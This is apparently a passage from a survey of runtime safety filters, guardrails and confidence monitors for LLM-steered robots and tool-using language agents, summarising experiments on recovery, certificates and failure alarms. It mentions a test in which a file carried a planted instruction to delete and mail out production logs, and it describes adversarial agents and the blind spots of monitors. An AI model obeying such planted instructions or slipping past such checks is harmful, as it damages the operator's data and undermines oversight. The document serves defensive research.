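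### What happens when the filter is wrong

All of this depends on three ingredients: a model of how actions change the state, a definition of failure, and a fallback.

An error in the model can be fatal. If the road is icy and the brakes work half as well as the filter assumes, the car needs 150 metres to stop, but the filter won't brake until about 75 metres remain. An overly pessimistic model causes needless braking. One remedy is to estimate the model from data and allow for error in the estimate. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* for small wheeled robots steered by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recorded 600 steps of noisy driving in an empty space and used the data to compute a region for each plan, large enough to contain every position the robot might reach. If the region touched an obstacle,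 the software adjusted the plan or fell back on an earlier plan that ended in a stop.

The robots did not collide with anything, and could pass within 0.1 metres of an obstacle. A filter that looked only one step ahead needed 0.5 metres of clearance and still allowed some collisions. The drawback was computing time, which rose from 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan to 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them at once, and that it can always brake to a halt and stay there.

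A wrong definition of failure is harder to notice because the filter will appear to work. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, which is harmless in itself, but the child may take a metal one and put it in the microwave a few steps later. A filter would catch this only if its failure set included metal in microwaves and its model covered what children do with vague advice. The system cannot observe some failures even after they happen, such as the effect of a hurtful remark on a reader, so in practice a filter can guard only against states that the AI system itself assesses as failures.

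A poor fallback usually makes a filter too cautious. As long as the filter predicts correctly what the fallback can do, it stays safe by interrupting more often. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a side pocket. Model predictive shielding left the main controller in charge for 55.3% of steps and kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it never reached the goal. Another standard design left the main controller in charge for 28.8% of steps and also failed. A third, called gatekeeper, tested whether the robot could safely continue for up to ten seconds before it switched to the fallback. It left the main controller in charge for 87.5% of steps and reached the goal. These are averages over only five trials, but the first two filters clearly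 did worse because they judged the robot by what its fallback could do from a nearby state, and so rejected plans that would have been safe.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the fallback, removes the guarantee, and it turns up in an attempt to build such a filter for language agents.

### Training a language model to steer back

Most safety systems for language agents detect or block bad behaviour. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, names recovery as the remaining challenge. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking may itself be dangerous. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its output, the car keeps going and hits the obstacle.

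They built their guardrail, ReGuard, by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. It takes a text description of the situation and gives each possible action a reach-avoid value. The monitor uses the sign of this value, and the fallback is the action with the highest value. A simulator supplied the margins during training, so the model learned from what happened to the car or the shopping cart and did not need text labeled safe or unsafe.

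In the main test, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the model chooses at each step whether to steer left, right or straight on. The car cannot stop, so refusing to act is never safe. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a policy that had access to the exact simulator state, with five general models that they simply prompted, and with two "myopic" policies. The myopic policies learned from a score for each single action. In one case the score came from agreement with the policy that had the exact state, and in the other from a language model's opinion on whether the action would keep the car safe. With each policy steering the car throughout, the results were:

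| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, scored against the exact-state policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, scored by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The other three prompted models succeeded 22–23% of the time. All five are now old, and GPT-5 had little room to reason, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The gap between the two myopic policies is more informative. Scores for single actions can train a good policy if the scorer already knows how things will turn out, but success fell by almost half when the scorer lacked that knowledge.

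Pandya and colleagues also tested the monitor separately from the steering. To measure accuracy, they let a proposed action go ahead, handed control to the guardrail's own recovery policy, and compared the outcome with the monitor's prediction. ReGuard passed 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy then succeeded, but flagged only 56% of those from which the policy then failed, so it overestimated its ability to recover. To measure conservativeness, they counted how often a monitor rejected an action even though the best available recovery policy could still have saved the car. ReGuard did this 1% of the time and GPT-5 94%.

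In a second experiment, three Llama models of different sizes drove the simulated cars, and the guardrails intervened only when their monitors raised an alarm. Pandya and colleagues compared these guardrails with LlamaGuard, an existing model that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe, which they retrained to predict whether the *next* state would be a failure. When LlamaGuard raised an alarm, the simulation stopped, which would not be possible for a real car about to crash. Stopping gave LlamaGuard the lowest failure rate, but no more cars reached the goal than with no guardrail.

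They then gave LlamaGuard a recovery policy to call on. One of the two they tried was the myopic policy that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout. The success rate still did not improve much, because the alarm came when the car was already too close to turn away. This is strong evidence against judging steps one at a time, since the recovery policy was good and only the timing of the alarm was wrong. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers.

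The second environment is closer to office work. An agent must bring an over-budget shopping cart down to $50 or less by removing at most five items before checkout. Every removal lowers the total and so looks like progress, but a poor choice can make the budget impossible to meet. Suppose the cart stands at $90, two removals are left, and the most expensive items cost $25 and $20. Removing those two brings the total to $45. If the agent removes a $5 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $60. ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. The untrained Llama models managed four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods, but GPT-4o's result suggests that special training may be unnecessary where a general model can already handle the task.

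In the last environment, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver, played by another Llama model. When ReGuard gave advice only after its monitor raised an alarm, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. A more stubborn driver, who did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent, improved from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out how to recover. It also intervened at 62% and 72% of steps, more often than most human drivers would tolerate.

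### A certificate from ordinary logs

ReGuard has no formal guarantee. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, get one by attempting much less. Their filter forbids certain tool calls in certain states but does not steer the agent back to safety. It guarantees an upper limit on the probability that any agent behind it will do irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps.

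An agent's transcript can be any length, so engineers first summarise it with a few Boolean facts, such as "the agent has write access" or "the user has confirmed". Each combination of true and false values is one state. The result is a Markov chain like the one used earlier for repair, except that the next state also depends on which type of tool call the agent makes. Once a run enters a harmful state, it cannot leave. A special action, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the run safely.

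Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps from state s that any agent could cause while obeying the filter. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. Elsewhere,

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

The maximum allows for an incompetent or hostile agent, so the limit still holds if someone replaces the model, as long as the tools, permissions and environment stay the same.

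Nobody knows the probabilities P, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and then assume the worst values that the data allow. For an action with k possible outcomes and n recorded uses, the true probabilities lie within a total distance β of the observed ones, where

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2^k − 2) R / δ ) )

R is the number of state-action pairs, and 1 − δ is the confidence that all the estimates hold at once. With two outcomes, 200 pairs and 95% confidence, if a call misfires in 12% of 1,000 recorded uses, the calculation has to allow for a true misfire rate of up to about 19%. With 10,000 uses and the same observed rate, the limit drops to about 14%.

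The logs must record the state, the action and the outcome at every step, and someone must list everything each call could return. The engineers must also set n for each state-action pair before they look at the data. Any pair with too few records counts as completely unknown, and the filter blocks it if it could lead to harm, so the logs don't need to contain any accidents.

The operator chooses a risk budget, and an algorithm forbids actions one at a time until the calculated risk is within that budget. Baheri and Wei first tried this on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. With a budget of 10% and 12,000 logged runs, the resulting filter had a certified risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. They repeated the process on 100 new sets of logs, and the true risk stayed below the certified risk every time. The drawback is that the filter forbade about half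 of all state-action pairs.

The second environment was a simulated file system with a budget of 5% and runs of at most ten tool calls. The agent had to change a production file after obtaining confirmation. It could cause harm by changing permissions in production too early and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did either. A simpler filter used the observed frequencies as its probability estimates, so it gave these unseen dangers a probability of zero. It certified no risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. With Baheri and Wei's filter, which forbade 4.2% of state-action pairs, the same adversarial agent caused no harm.

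They then put the scripted agent and three open-weight models behind this filter without refitting it. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model ran at two randomness settings, making seven controllers in total, with 150 runs each. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the share of runs that caused harm ranged from 0% to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 runs caused harm.

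The model's behavior after a block matters more for recovery. The filter refused the forbidden call and let the model try again, ending the run only after four refusals in a row. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. After a refusal it often went back and obtained the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. Halting at the first forbidden call would have prevented the same harm but also those recoveries. The certificate limits harm but does not show whether the agent can still succeed. The smallest model, at its non-random setting, made the forbidden call first every time and never completed the task.

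### Can this work without known dynamics or an agreed failure set?

Engineers know the equations that describe how a car moves, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. Office and web work has neither known equations nor an agreed definition of failure. A website can change overnight, a colleague may answer an email in many ways, and two managers may disagree about whether a blunt reply to a customer did any damage.

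Bajcsy and Fisac answer the first half of this objection by replacing physical coordinates with the internal representation that an AI model builds during an interaction. A filter would learn how this representation changes and plan against the worst plausible human response. For the second half, they suggest drawing the failure set from designers' rules, the common sense in language models, users' explicit feedback, and needs the system infers from users' behavior. They concede that such methods will probably give only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which would not rule out rare disasters. Pandya and colleagues implemented part of the proposal, but they needed a simulator with reliable outcomes, and they acknowledge that many agent tasks have no such simulator. Each of their guardrails also enforces one fixed definition of failure.

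Baheri and Wei's method handles dynamics better, because it needs to predict only a handful of facts and can learn to do so from logs that companies already keep. It assumes, however, that these facts and the action together contain everything in the transcript that affects the next state. They tested this assumption by checking whether earlier states still helped to predict the next one, and found that in the file system earlier states did not help. When they deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. But passing the test proves little, since it covers only situations in the logs and only one earlier state at a time.

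The failure set is the harder part. Software can easily record that a deletion has run or a payment has gone out, but it can less easily record that a contract went to the wrong client, because that depends on what the user meant. One workaround is to require a person to confirm every message, since software can check whether the confirmation was given. This may be reasonable for agents with a few dangerous tools, but it would remove much of the point of an assistant that sends dozens of messages a day.

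The assumption that HALT is always safe also gets too little scrutiny. Office agents can usually stop more safely than cars, because files usually stay unchanged while a human takes over. But an agent that has taken a website offline to update it, or has moved half the records from one database to another, may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. A filter for such work would need a fallback that can finish or reverse the job, and would have to test that fallback before the agent began.

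## Robot experiments: uncertainty alarms compared with closed-loop results

A fallback is easier to test on a robot than on an office agent, because researchers can reset a robot, or a simulation of one, to a chosen state and run it again. They can then check whether an error did any harm, whether the robot could recover from it, and whether an uncertainty alarm would have helped.

### Scoring an error by the decision it spoiled

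A self-driving car has a predictor, which forecasts what the people around it will do, and a planner, which uses the forecast to choose the car's movements. Engineers usually grade the predictor by its displacement error, the average distance between where it expected people to go and where they went. This is an open-loop measure, and a wrong forecast about a car three streets away counts as much as one about a cyclist alongside. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, instead score a prediction error by how much it worsened the robot's own decision. Their starting point is regret:

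regret = max over plans a of R(a, h) − R(â, h)

Here h is what the people actually did, â is the plan the robot carried out, and R is the planner's own reward, which in the driving tests combined progress, lane-keeping, control effort and a collision penalty. Regret is calculated afterwards, when h is known. If the robot's plan was still the best one, regret is zero, no matter how bad the forecast was.

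Suppose a robot car forecasts that a distant car will turn off the road, but that car goes straight on and ends up 30 metres from the forecast position. Given what happened, driving on has a reward of 3 and braking a reward of 1. The robot drove on, so its regret (the best available reward minus the reward it got) is 0. On another street, the robot forecasts that a cyclist will ride one metre further to the right than the cyclist does. Driving on now has a reward of −2, because the robot clips the bicycle, and braking has a reward of 1. The robot drove on again, so its regret is 3. The displacement error was thirty times larger in the first case, although only the second mistake caused harm.

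Rewards are hard to compare between scenes, however. In one simulated scene, the car wrongly expected a stopped truck to accelerate and collided during a lane change, for a regret of 11.4. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at an intersection, for a regret of 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert each reward into a probability,

P(a) = exp(R(a, h)) / Σ exp(R(a′, h)),

and subtract the probability of the executed plan from that of the best one. For the cyclist, this gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The truck scene scores 0.56 and the intersection 0.34, which matches the intuition that the first decision was worse. The probability version also works for planners that have no explicit reward.

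The conversion gives a failure a lower score when several plans were about equally good. When the reward gap is as large as 11, the executed plan's probability is practically zero, so the score is the probability of the best plan. A crash that the car could have avoided in two equally good ways would therefore score at most 0.5, even though the second option hardly makes the crash more excusable.

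To see whether regret finds the errors that matter, Nakamura and colleagues ran a car through 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The scenes with the largest displacement errors overlapped by only 35% with those that had the highest regret. They then set aside 20 scenes, retrained the predictor on different selections from the other 76, and let the car drive again in the scenes they had set aside:

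| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost, 3 high-regret scenes | Collision cost, 17 low-regret scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.41 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 | 0.50 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.49 |

Retraining on the 20 highest-regret scenes cut the collision cost in difficult scenes by 65%, about twice as much as retraining on 20 random ones. The size of that advantage is very uncertain because the test included only three difficult scenes. The last column shows that in the low-regret scenes, where the old forecast errors had been harmless, retraining on the lowest-regret data reduced the forecast error by more than a third but did not reduce the collision cost.

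Regret partly accounts for repair. The robot replans many times in a scene and the score adds up the regret of each plan, so an error that the robot corrects at the next replanning adds little. But regret can only be calculated in hindsight, and the formula holds people's behavior fixed, although they might have reacted to a different plan. It also doesn't directly measure whether the robot could have recovered once it was in trouble.

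### Starting robots from states that have already gone wrong

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with a benchmark for policies that control robot arms. Most of these are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The benchmark contains 2,000 states in which a task has gone wrong but can still succeed. The arm may have gone to the wrong object, lost its grip or pushed something out of place. Half of the states are in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, and half are in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots.

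These states came from three sources. Natural deviations came from ordinary runs in which a policy made a mistake and went on to fail. For perturbed runs, Li and colleagues added random offsets to the arm's movements during the first 150 steps, then stopped interfering. For rare situations, a human operator steered the arm into a bad state, then finished the task by hand to show that it was still possible.

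Three annotators watched each recording and marked the point where the run went off course and never recovered. To test a policy, the software resets the simulator, replays the recorded actions up to that point, and gives the policy control with the original instruction. In the replay checks, the arm and the objects had to end up within 2 millimetres of their recorded positions. Replaying the actions lets every policy start from the same mistake, which is impossible if each is judged on its own errors.

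The recovery rates are useful for comparing policies, but they do not estimate how often robots recover from their errors in ordinary work, because the states were selected in two steps. The annotators discarded states with irreversible damage and mistakes that a policy soon corrected by itself. Li and colleagues then had four policies try each remaining state five times, and kept only states with 2 to 18 successes in 20 attempts.

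On 200 test states per simulator, the results were:

| Simulator | Policy | Success from a clean start | Success from a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% |
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% |
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.2% | 37.8% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.8% | 59.5% |
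| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.0% | 49.3% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.7% | 33.0% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.5% | 32.6% |

Success from a clean start only partly predicts how well a robot model recovers from errors. LingBot-VA ranked first on both measures in RoboTwin, and π0 ranked last on both in LIBERO. However, UnifoLM finished fewer than half of the LIBERO tasks that had gone wrong, though it almost never failed from a clean start. In RoboTwin, Fast-WAM beat X-VLA by 27 percentage points from a clean start, but the two tied after a deviation, so a buyer could not tell from their clean-start scores how they compare at recovering from mistakes.

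A single recovery rate also hides large differences between situations. LingBot-VA succeeded 86% of the time when the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object, but only 22% of the time when this happened while putting the object down. Fast-WAM succeeded 65% of the time in the second situation. That comparison is based on 23 states, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

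In RoboTwin, policies were especially bad at recovering from their own natural failures. The four policies whose runs supplied the failure states recovered from their own states 15–20% of the time, while the best other policy recovered from the same states 58–70% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how the states were selected, since each was included only after the policy had failed from it. Even so, most of these states were in the recoverable set. Asking the same agent to try again may therefore be a poor remedy, even when a different agent would succeed.

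Each policy starts the test with a full new step budget and an empty history, whereas a robot partway through a real task has already used some of its time. The test is more lenient in this respect, so the measured rates are closer to how often a policy recovers after a handover than to how often it would recover within the remaining budget.

### Does a policy's uncertainty predict its failure?

A robot arm can miss a cup and still go through the motions of placing it, with no drop in confidence. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) starts from this problem. A VLA policy learns by imitating demonstrated movements, and nothing in that training teaches it to recognise a failing attempt. Godwin tested whether confidence during a run could distinguish runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, but did not measure confidence at the moment of a missed grasp.

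The policy, OpenVLA, outputs each movement as seven tokens, so its confidence at each step comes from token probabilities, as it can in a language agent. This confidence had an AUROC of 0.45 on 100 test set-ups in LIBERO and about 0.56 on a smaller validation set. These results suggest that it was no better than chance.

Godwin then retrained the policy on pairs of moments from successful and failed runs of the same task, penalising it unless its confidence was higher in the successful run by a set margin. This raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.73, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%, possibly because changing the probabilities also changed which movements the policy chose. A simple classifier that read the original policy's internal state reached 0.64 without changing the policy's actions. The test was too small to show which method ranks failures better. The original policy's internal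 state therefore contained some information about failure that was missing from its output probabilities.

Other scores measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compare the policy's internal representation of a scene with its representations of the training demonstrations. The score is low near familiar examples and rises towards 1 far from them. It predicted well which *tasks* a policy would fail, with a rank correlation of 0.75–0.77 between uncertainty and failure. But counting the demonstrations for each task did at least as well, at 0.82.

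The results were much weaker within a task, where a monitor has to choose which runs to flag. The four main scores, two of which measured disagreement between separately trained policies, had AUROCs of 0.54–0.61 for failure. Much of this weakness may be unavoidable, because by that stage of training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the *same* starting state, which no score computed at the start could predict.

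When Keller and colleagues deliberately altered the inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction, the AUROC within tasks rose to 0.75–0.79. Uncertainty was useful here because the inputs had observably changed in ways the policy had not learned to handle. But the scores did not reliably indicate how much a change hurt performance. They detected mild image noise that did not reduce success at all. Among the changes that one score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail completely.

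*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that uncertainty can work as an alarm during a run. A flow-based policy turns random noise step by step into a sensible sequence of arm movements. Römer and colleagues trained two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders and measured uncertainty by how much the copies' steps differed. The copies should agree if the demonstrations make it clear what to do. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, so they didn't have to collect failures.

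Across simulated tasks and a real robot arm, this disagreement detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes on which it raised no alarm. The next best method reached 64%. Most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. The new method raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that react to unfamiliar images. Those detectors raised more false alarms because the policy could often cope with an unfamiliar background. But the new method's 72% and 81% figures together imply that it caught only about 63% of failures. Running four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the real robot from 73% to 78%, but increased the monitoring time per decision from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds.

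Whether such a score improves decisions also depends on how accurate the underlying model is. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied classifiers that recognise human activities, which a robot might use to decide whether to act or defer to a fallback. When they trained a classifier on too little data, its uncertainty was a weak and unstable predictor of its errors. The uncertainty became useful above an accuracy of about 33% on one dataset, 58% on another and 70% on the third, so there is no general accuracy threshold.

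Above these levels, it hardly mattered which of seven uncertainty measures they used. On the middle dataset, the measures agreed on at least 97.8% of decisions to act or defer. The choice of threshold mattered far more. If the robot acted on every prediction, 36.5% of its actions were wrong. If it acted only on the most confident tenth, 19.9% were. To choose between such settings, Gaus and colleagues use an expected cost:

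cost = (cost of an error × error rate when acting × share acted on) + (cost of deferring × share deferred)

Count the loss from deferring once as 1. If an error is twice as bad as deferring, acting every time has an expected loss of 2 × 0.365 = 0.73 per decision, while acting only on the top tenth and deferring on the rest has an expected loss of 2 × 0.199 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.94, so the robot should always act. If an error is twenty times as bad, the expected losses are 7.3 and 1.3, and the robot should usually defer. The best policy can therefore reverse with the severity of an error, even when the uncertainty scores stay the same. The formula treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that the fallback never fails, which is a serious omission. In a simple simulation of a robot passing through a narrow gap, collisions rose substantially when the fallback was to drive straight on instead of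 waiting.

A single score also does not show what the robot is unsure about. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) separates doubt about which object an instruction refers to, doubt about whether an action will work, and doubt about whether the scene has really changed. Asking the user may settle the first but is unlikely to help the robot grip a slippery cup.

### What should trigger a recovery?

An early rule for when a monitor should start a recovery was based on the controller's own uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues cite *Introspective Visuomotor Control*, a 2021 study by Hung, Sun and colleagues that used uncertainty in a camera-driven controller for failure recovery. They class such methods as component-level because the methods look for faults in one part of the system without checking whether those faults affect what the robot achieves.

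More recent work can separate what triggers a recovery from the recovery itself. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained robot arms by trial and error on three tasks: removing the middle block from a stack, fitting a nut onto a peg, and plugging in a USB connector. The first two were simulated and the third used a real arm. Before each action, a second network, the safety critic, estimated the risk that the action would lead to a violation, such as a dropped nut or too much force, and how well its training data supported that estimate. If a monitor rejected the action, a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations took over until the arm's proposed actions were acceptable again.

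Shithil and Liu kept the recovery policy the same and changed only the trigger. Adding up their average counts for the three tasks gives these totals of unsafe events during training:

| Trigger for recovery | Unsafe events | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 776 | |
| Uncertainty alone | about 695 | 10% |
| Predicted risk alone | 626 | 19% |
| Either risk or uncertainty | 479 | 38% |

The combined trigger also gave the highest success rates. On the real USB task, success rose from 66% with risk alone to 83%, and unsafe events fell from 32 to 15. Shithil and Liu plausibly attribute this to the uncertainty test catching actions that the critic rates as low-risk merely because they are unlike anything in its training data.

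This is good evidence that risk and uncertainty complement each other. However, the uncertainty is in the critic's estimate of risk, not in the policy's choice of action, so the experiment does not show that step confidence makes a good second trigger. Some of the benefit may also come from more frequent intervention, because a rule that fires on either signal fires at least as often as a rule that uses only one of them with the same threshold. Gaus and colleagues controlled for this by comparing uncertainty measures at the same rate of autonomous action, and a comparison of triggers needs a similar control.

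In *DUGM-R*, Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) use predicted risk alone to decide when a small wheeled robot moving among people should switch to a recovery policy. They trained an ordinary navigation policy, froze it, and recorded 50,000 simulated runs without the recovery policy. They used these runs to train a network to estimate whether the robot would collide within the next four seconds if the navigation policy stayed in control. The network learned from what happened after each state, including any correction the navigation policy made, so its estimate is closed-loop. A risk score above 0.634 starts the recovery policy, and the threshold for handing control back is half as high. On validation runs, this trigger caught 90% of the dangerous cases with a false-positive rate of 1.14%.

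The robot does not know exactly where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, so its map spreads the pedestrian's predicted position over a wider area the further ahead it predicts. This uncertainty can raise the predicted risk if the pedestrian might cross the robot's path, but need not if the pedestrian is walking away. This seems a better use of uncertainty than a separate alarm, because the effect depends on whether the uncertainty could change the outcome.

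RoboRecover also tests when to intervene. When π0.5 started from the deviation points in LIBERO, it finished 64.4% of the tasks. Moving the simulation back 30 steps before handing over control raised this to 74.0%. Li and colleagues then let the policy act first and moved the simulation back only when a monitor, trained on images from before and after such deviations, raised an alarm, and success reached 77.0%. When a separate controller made a 30-step correction instead, success was 71.2% if the correction came before the policy acted and 75.5% if it came at the alarm. Waiting for an alarm avoids interrupting the policy when it is working, but it also gives the policy an extra attempt before the repair, and the experiment does not separate these two advantages.

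All of these triggers detect whether the robot is in trouble, but not whether the available recovery would do any better. A collision that recovery cannot prevent sets off a risk alarm just as an avoidable one does. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives instead. At each decision point, the robot can let the policy continue, move the camera for a better view and query the policy again, or plan a new path to grasp the object. A learned model predicts where each option would lead, and a second network scores the predicted progress on the task. The robot then takes the option with the highest score, without using a threshold for risk or uncertainty.

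Wen and colleagues tested choosing the robot's next step by predicted progress on five simulated tasks, in which they either hid the target object from the camera or made it slip. The policy alone succeeded in 13.3% of runs. The best fixed strategy, which always used the same kind of repair, reached 21.7%, and choosing by predicted progress reached 30.0%. No fixed strategy was best for both disturbances, which makes sense, since a better view does not undo a slip. The robot had to move its camera before every decision, even when it then chose to continue. The score measures only progress, so the robot could choose a fast option that might break something.

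### What carries over to language agents

The design of these experiments applies to language agents better than their numbers do. An evaluator can put several language agents into the same bad state, compare their recovery with their ordinary success, and test different triggers while keeping the recovery method fixed. RoboRecover also gives a reason to try a different model for the repair, although whether language models are as bad as robot policies at recovering from their own failures would need to be tested separately.

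An evaluator can reset a language agent's files or a test database, but not a live website or a colleague's memory of an email. RoboRecover also clears the agent's history, which does little harm if the camera shows everything that matters. But a language agent's history contains the instructions, the results so far and often the mistaken belief that caused the error. The evaluator has to keep that history to test whether the original agent can recover, because removing it tests how well a fresh agent takes over.

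Robot researchers can also produce outcomes easily, because simulators already contain the physics. They can simulate fifty thousand runs of a delivery robot, but simulating fifty thousand realistic negotiations with a supplier would require a convincing model of the supplier. Computing familiarity scores like those of Keller and colleagues requires access to the policy's training examples and internal state, which users of a commercial language model do not have.

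The time scales also differ. The USB task lasts at most 12 seconds, and a collision warning has to cover only the next four seconds. A coding agent may introduce a fault that nobody notices until the software runs a week later. A risk estimate that covers only the agent's next few actions would miss that failure, and training an estimate over the whole week would require someone to trace each failure back to the action that caused it.

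Office work also lacks the agreed failure states of robot experiments, such as a collision or excessive force. But even a robot benchmark with clear failure states can leave out the most serious failures. RoboRecover excludes irreversible damage because its purpose is to compare recovery, so breaking a glass would not lower a policy's score. For an agent with access to payments or production data, an evaluator would have to count runs with irreversible damage separately, because the agent could have a high recovery rate on the other runs and still make a few very damaging mistakes.

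## Tracking a language agent's confidence through long tasks

If a language agent's early statements of confidence showed which runs would fail, a monitor could step in before the agent used up its budget or did damage. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether early confidence predicts failure on research tasks in which an agent may search the web for dozens of steps before it answers.

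### Halfway through a run and at the end

The agents ran on five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters to Kimi K2.6 with a trillion. They could search Google and read web pages, up to 80 times per run. They were given 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Each model attempted each question eight times, for a total of nearly 26,000 runs. BrowseComp runs averaged 32 steps, and 32% of them ended with the right answer.

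At every step the agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and Li and colleagues calculated four more scores from its token probabilities. They cut each run of at least 11 steps at every tenth of its length and measured how well the scores up to that point ranked failures above successes. At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score had an AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run none reached 0.70. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for each model. Its last two columns are for TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that three of the models also attempted.

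| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Command line, halfway | Command line, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.88 | | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.67 | 0.82 | | |

Processing the scores further hardly helped. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

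An alarm built on these numbers would be poor. Halfway through a run, an alarm triggered by any confidence below 0.9 caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the runs it flagged went on to fail. About 62% of all runs failed, so this was barely better than flagging every run. At the end, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. A live monitor would also have to estimate when a run is half over, since nobody knows its length until it ends.

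The main prompt asked how likely the *step* was to turn up relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. An agent can be right that a search will return something useful and still never find the answer. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts that asked about the final answer, using one model on two of the benchmarks. The ranking was again weak early on and improved sharply late in the run, so the wording probably doesn't explain the weakness. Their finding that agents are badly overconfident is less secure. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77% and only 31% of runs succeeded, but the 77% was confidence that the step would turn up relevant information, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

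### Abandoned lines of search

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent was more confident in the two searches it abandoned than it was at first in the one that worked. It had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It started by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%, and switched to headmasters of Nobel laureates (60%). It then tried a search that combined the clues (55%), which led it to Francis L. Bartels, and by the last step its confidence was 95%.

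To count switches, Li and colleagues searched the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In a check against 200 human-labelled runs, nearly every switch this method found was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches. Even so, it found at least one switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, 70% on BrowseComp-zh and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches each.

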